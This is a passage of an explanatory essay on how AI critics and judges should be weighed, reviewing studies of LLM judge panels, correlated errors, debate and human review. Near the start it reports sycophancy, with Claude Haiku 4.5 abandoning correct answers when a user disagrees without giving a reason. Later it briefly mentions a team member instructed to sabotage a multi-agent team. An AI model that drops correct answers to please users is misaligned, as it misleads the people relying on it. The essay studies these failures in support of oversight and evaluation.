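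A changed answer does not show that the author understood the criticism. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows this with an arithmetic task in which models track two counters through many rounds of a program. After the model answered, a user disagreed without giving a reason. The researchers also replayed each conversation without the disagreement to see how often the answer would have changed anyway.

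Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to a challenge by recalculating. It showed its working in 15% of replies when nobody disagreed, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When it replied to a fairly confident opposing opinion without showing its working, it changed its answer 98% of the time, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. If every challenge had been correct, both models would have looked good at accepting criticism.

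A model can also keep its answer without understanding it. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 full written derivations, presented as its own work. Correct derivations helped it keep right answers, but under some challenges, derivations with one planted error also helped it keep wrong ones. Sonnet could still tell the two kinds apart to some extent. Under those challenges, it corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies and abandoned the correct one in only 6% and 4%. On a new set of problems, the protective effect of correct derivations was no longer clear.

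Even Sonnet's recalculations do not show that it grasped a reason, because the user had not given one. The challenge prompted Sonnet to check its answer, and the result came from that check. That is good enough for a single answer, but an author that understands a reason should also be able to apply it elsewhere. In the file-opening program that CriticGPT reviewed, the fault was a check on how the path begins. An author that understood the objection would look for the same fault in other functions instead of merely complying by changing the quoted line.

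A team can measure u and v for its own author by collecting about 100 wrong answers with sound objections and 100 right answers with unsound ones. The two sets of objections should match in length, tone and detail, so the author can't tell them apart by style. The team should also ask the author to reconsider the same answers with no objection, since it would change some of them anyway. If the author changes its answer about equally often in both sets, it is reacting to being challenged. In that case, improving the critic will help less than giving the author a better way to check the critic's objections.

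## Weighing several critics against one another

Critics reviewing the same answer often disagree, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one. Under Longino's tempered equality, every qualified critic gets a hearing and more competent critics have more authority, but she gives no formula for turning competence into weight. Developers often just let the critics vote. If nine critics are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time.

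### Nine judges, about two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Each dataset had 1,000 items, and 100 people had labelled each item. Kohli counted the most common human label as right.

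Kohli then measured the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. On MNLI the average correlation, φ, was 0.391. If k judges are equally error-prone and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of a single judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

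effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This panel is worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. Five judges with the same correlation, φ, would be worth 1.95 votes, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Li and Yu (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three tasks and still got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes by a similar measure.

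| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Votes weighted by each judge's accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Votes weighted by estimated error habits | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |

Two methods of combining the judges' votes barely helped. One weighted votes by each judge's accuracy on other items with known answers, and the other adjusted for each judge's error habits, estimated with a standard statistical method that needs no answer key. Neither can correct the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong. Kohli's model, which assumes that judges err independently, predicts fewer than one such item. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456 and lowered the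 panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Some of these items have no clearly right answer. People could reasonably disagree about whether "a musician is performing for an audience" follows from "a man is playing guitar on a stage", and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people did disagree. Nine models that share a minority reading all count as wrong, even if their reading is defensible. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the answers are fixed, the panel was worth 1.99 votes, and the best judge scored 95.5%, compared with 92.7% for the panel's vote.

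Kohli also estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three datasets. That comparison favours people because their own majority defines the right answer, so a misconception shared by most annotators would never count as an error.

More effective votes don't always mean a more accurate panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 RewardBench pairs. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.41 votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Five small open models were worth 2.77 votes and were right 70.5% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 had the most effective votes, 3.83, and scored 91.5%. (On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did beat the three strong models, by 71.3% to 68.0%.)

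The formula is more useful as a warning about statistics. Ten judges who each compare two systems on 100 items produce 1,000 votes but fewer than 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found that treating the votes as independent could make a difference look significant in 28% of comparisons where a test that counted items did not.

### When models agree on a wrong answer

A model's agreement with itself can also be misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the results of asking OpenAI models each question 50 times. On the GPQA science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases.

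Other developers' models share some of these confident errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of 46 shared questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14, where chance would predict about five. With Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap was six of 12, which could be luck. Ding calls this check exploratory, and a few of the answer keys look doubtful. On one question, all four models tested chose D, but the key lists B.

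Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. A majority vote of the models scored 84.3%, about ten points above the average model but below four of the 15. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

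At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% is therefore a poor sign that the collective "knows" the answer, though Manrique and colleagues take it as one.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Knowing how strongly each pair of critics' errors are correlated is not enough to predict how a group will do. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question and two groups of three critics, X, Y and Z:

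| Critics who are wrong | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Kind 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | X, Y and Z | X | Y | Z |
| Group B | nobody | X and Y | X and Z | Y and Z |

In both groups, each critic is wrong half the time, and no two critics' errors are correlated. The formula gives both groups three effective votes. But on yes/no questions, group A's majority is right 75% of the time and group B's only 25%, even though at least one critic in group B is right on every question.

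Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't show how often a whole group fails together. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no method that selects one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Across 67 models, β was 5.2% on competition maths (17 of 330 problems), so perfect selection could have reached 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. For 18 models on hard programming problems, β was 7.9%, though that is only five of 63 problems.

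Multiple-choice tests hide such failures for the same reason they make the Colombian panel look better than it is. With the options shown, at least one model correctly answered each of 79 GPQA questions. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that every model missed.

This limit applies only to choosing among existing answers. Debate can produce a new answer, as it did in the download example, so a critic's reasons can be more useful than its vote.

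### Four ways to assign weight

When three critics have equal votes, two who are wrong outvote one who is right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different developers debate 1,754 questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone model was right on 175 of those, or about a quarter. Always siding with the lone model would be worse, because the published totals imply that the majority was right in at least 235 of the splits.

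A dissenting vote can also be a sign that the question has no clear answer. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges who saw conflicting evidence about a claim could report the conflict instead of taking a side. A panel of three wrongly took a side in 27 cases. In 13 of them, one judge had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it.

Weighting critics by track record is closer to what Longino had in mind. If critics' errors are independent, the best weight for a critic with accuracy p on yes/no questions is log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a critic with 90% accuracy rejects an answer, three with 70% accuracy accept it, and there is no other evidence either way. If their errors are independent, the lone critic has only a 41% chance of being right, so the answer should be accepted. But if the three always make the same mistakes, they amount to one critic with 70% accuracy, and the lone critic's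 chance of being right rises to 79%. A weighting scheme that ignores shared errors would still accept the answer, even though it is probably wrong.

An overall record can also silence a critic that has a mediocre score but is the only one to know the relevant tax rule.

Stated confidence is easy to collect, but it helps only if it tracks correctness. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model give a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. They extend the theorem that ordinary debate leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged, showing that this belief rises if agents weight what they read by confidence and confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. For example, if 60% of answers are right, and right answers carry an average confidence of 8 and wrong ones 6, the right answer gets 67% of the total weight.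 If the two confidence levels are swapped, it gets 53%, which is below the original 60%, so the exchange moves agents away from the right answer.

Ordinary models may not meet this condition. In one of Ding's tests, the correlation between GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence and its correctness on science questions was 0.21, with an interval that included zero. Without training to correct this, a critic who is right but hesitant can lose to two who are wrong but sound certain. Zhu and colleagues therefore used an answer key to train their models to state confidence accurately and to use it when reading other agents' answers. Averaged over six benchmarks, debate between the trained Qwen2.5-7B models scored 75.5%, against 74.3% for a simple vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 70.9% and 68.5%. The debates used far more answers than the votes. Rewarding accurate confidence added about two points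 for Qwen and one for Llama over similar training without that reward.

Deferring to the strongest model means ignoring every other critic, and it requires knowing which model is strongest. Qwen3-32B was the best of Kohli's nine judges on MNLI, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third, but Claude was the best on SNLI, which is the same task with different sentences. Picking the best model for each question is even harder. Chen tried four programs that chose a model based on the question, and the most successful captured 9% of the possible gain, too little to distinguish from zero.

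Models are also bad at deferring to an expert, even when they are told who the expert is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave one member of a four-model team NASA's reasons for ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon. Even when the others knew who the expert was, the team's ranking had 82% more error than the expert's own. In one exchange, the expert explained that a heating unit was unnecessary because spacesuits control temperature, but a teammate still proposed moving it up the list as a compromise. The same tendency protected teams from a member instructed to sabotage them. These teams used small, older models, so newer ones may defer more readily.

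### Hearing a critic without counting its vote

Each of these rules combines the decision to examine a critic's reasons with the decision to count its vote as separate evidence, and the two are better kept apart. Every competent critic's reasons should be examined, even if no other critic agrees, because lone critics are right often enough to matter and no weighting rule reliably identifies the ones who are. The author needs to check an objection only once, even if five critics raise it, and should count a critic's vote as separate evidence only if its errors have been shown to differ from the others'.

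In practice, someone merges duplicate objections and checks each distinct one by running the disputed line of code or opening the cited page. The result settles the matter, however many critics raised the objection. The number of critics can help decide what to check first.

A serious objection is that examining reasons may do harm if it means asking one more model for its opinion. He and colleagues also had a language model read the debates and decide when to overturn the majority, and the results were worse than keeping every majority decision. A small statistical program did better, using signs such as whether the lone model had held its position and offered new arguments. It was right in 81.2% of the cases where it changed the outcome. That figure is probably optimistic, because the team tuned the program's threshold on the same predictions they used to evaluate it. Some of the signs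 were also GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, so the program still relied partly on a model's judgement. The safer conclusion is that an examination should add information the critics did not already have.

When a few critics object, their objections should start a check instead of deciding the outcome. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on students' faulty programs. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. A veto, which rejected any comment that at least four judges objected to, caught 30.9% and kept 95.5% of the valid ones. But only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so in a batch of 1,000 the veto would reject about 23 bad comments and 42 good ones. That makes it a poor way to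 decide which comments to reject, but quite useful for picking out 65 for somebody to check. The threshold of four came from human-labelled examples, and another task would need its own.

Examining every answer that any critic flags catches more errors than examining only those a majority flags, but it takes more checks. Suppose an author gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and three critics each flag 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the critics' errors are independent, a majority vote flags 65 wrong answers and about seven right ones, while at least one critic flags 94 wrong answers and 128 right ones. Examining all of the latter finds 29 more errors but takes about 150 more checks. That is worthwhile if a check means running a test, but not if each one takes a lawyer an hour. The more the critics' errors overlap, the smaller the difference between the two methods.

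### Whether one strong judge is enough

Good evidence supports relying on one strong judge, at least for verdicts. The best judge matched or beat Kohli's panel on every dataset, and the best model beat the vote in the Colombian test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that taking the middle score from a small jury did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven sets of items. When Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models, weak members outvoted strong ones, and the majority vote scored on average ten points below the group's best member on a harder exam and two points below it on an easier mix.

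Groups do better when their members are about equally good. In the same study, three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. On a second set of questions, the advantage was two points and could have been due to chance.

Pappu and colleagues report that their teams fell up to 41.1% short of an ideal team that follows a correct member whenever there is one. Compared with the best single model, the teams were within two points on four of five benchmarks and 10.5 points worse on maths. When the prompt named the most expert model for each question, the teams beat the best single model on four benchmarks, by as much as eight points. That information comes from the answer key, so nobody has it in normal use, but the result shows that the other members had something to contribute.

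One strong judge is the right default when only a verdict is needed, provided someone has measured which judge is strongest on that kind of question. Adding weaker judges with equal votes will often make the verdict worse. The reason to add critics is the objections they find, but most of these studies compared only final answers or votes. None directly compares a strong judge alone with the same judge given a list of checked objections from other models. Until somebody runs that comparison, extra critics are easiest to justify where their objections take little effort to check and a missed error would do serious harm.

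### When a person should decide

Disagreement between critics is a reasonable guide to what a person should review, even though agreement is weak evidence. On MNLI, Kohli's panel disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, which contained about 251 of the 280 errors in the panel's vote. A person who reviewed only the disputed items would see about nine in ten of the errors, but would have to check about two thirds of the items. If that is too many, the disputed items with the most at stake should come first.

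The person should also check a random sample of the unanimous answers, because the other 29 errors are among them. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a similar check for factual claims. When a panel accepts a claim and its judges are likely to share a blind spot, the system checks the claim against outside sources.

Some disputes, including any about what the user wanted, should go to a person regardless of how the critics voted. If no available check can resolve an objection and a mistake would be serious, as with a drug dose or a court filing, someone qualified should decide and take responsibility. Other questions mainly require finding a missing document. Several of the hardest Colombian questions referred to a resolution that the models had not received or a ruling issued after their training, so adding more models to the vote could not have supplied the answer.

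It makes sense to show the person each objection, and the result of any check, before showing how many critics raised it. The person's decision can then go into each critic's record for that kind of question. Records built only from disputed cases would be misleading because they leave out every error that all the critics missed. The records should therefore also include results from the sample of unanimous cases.
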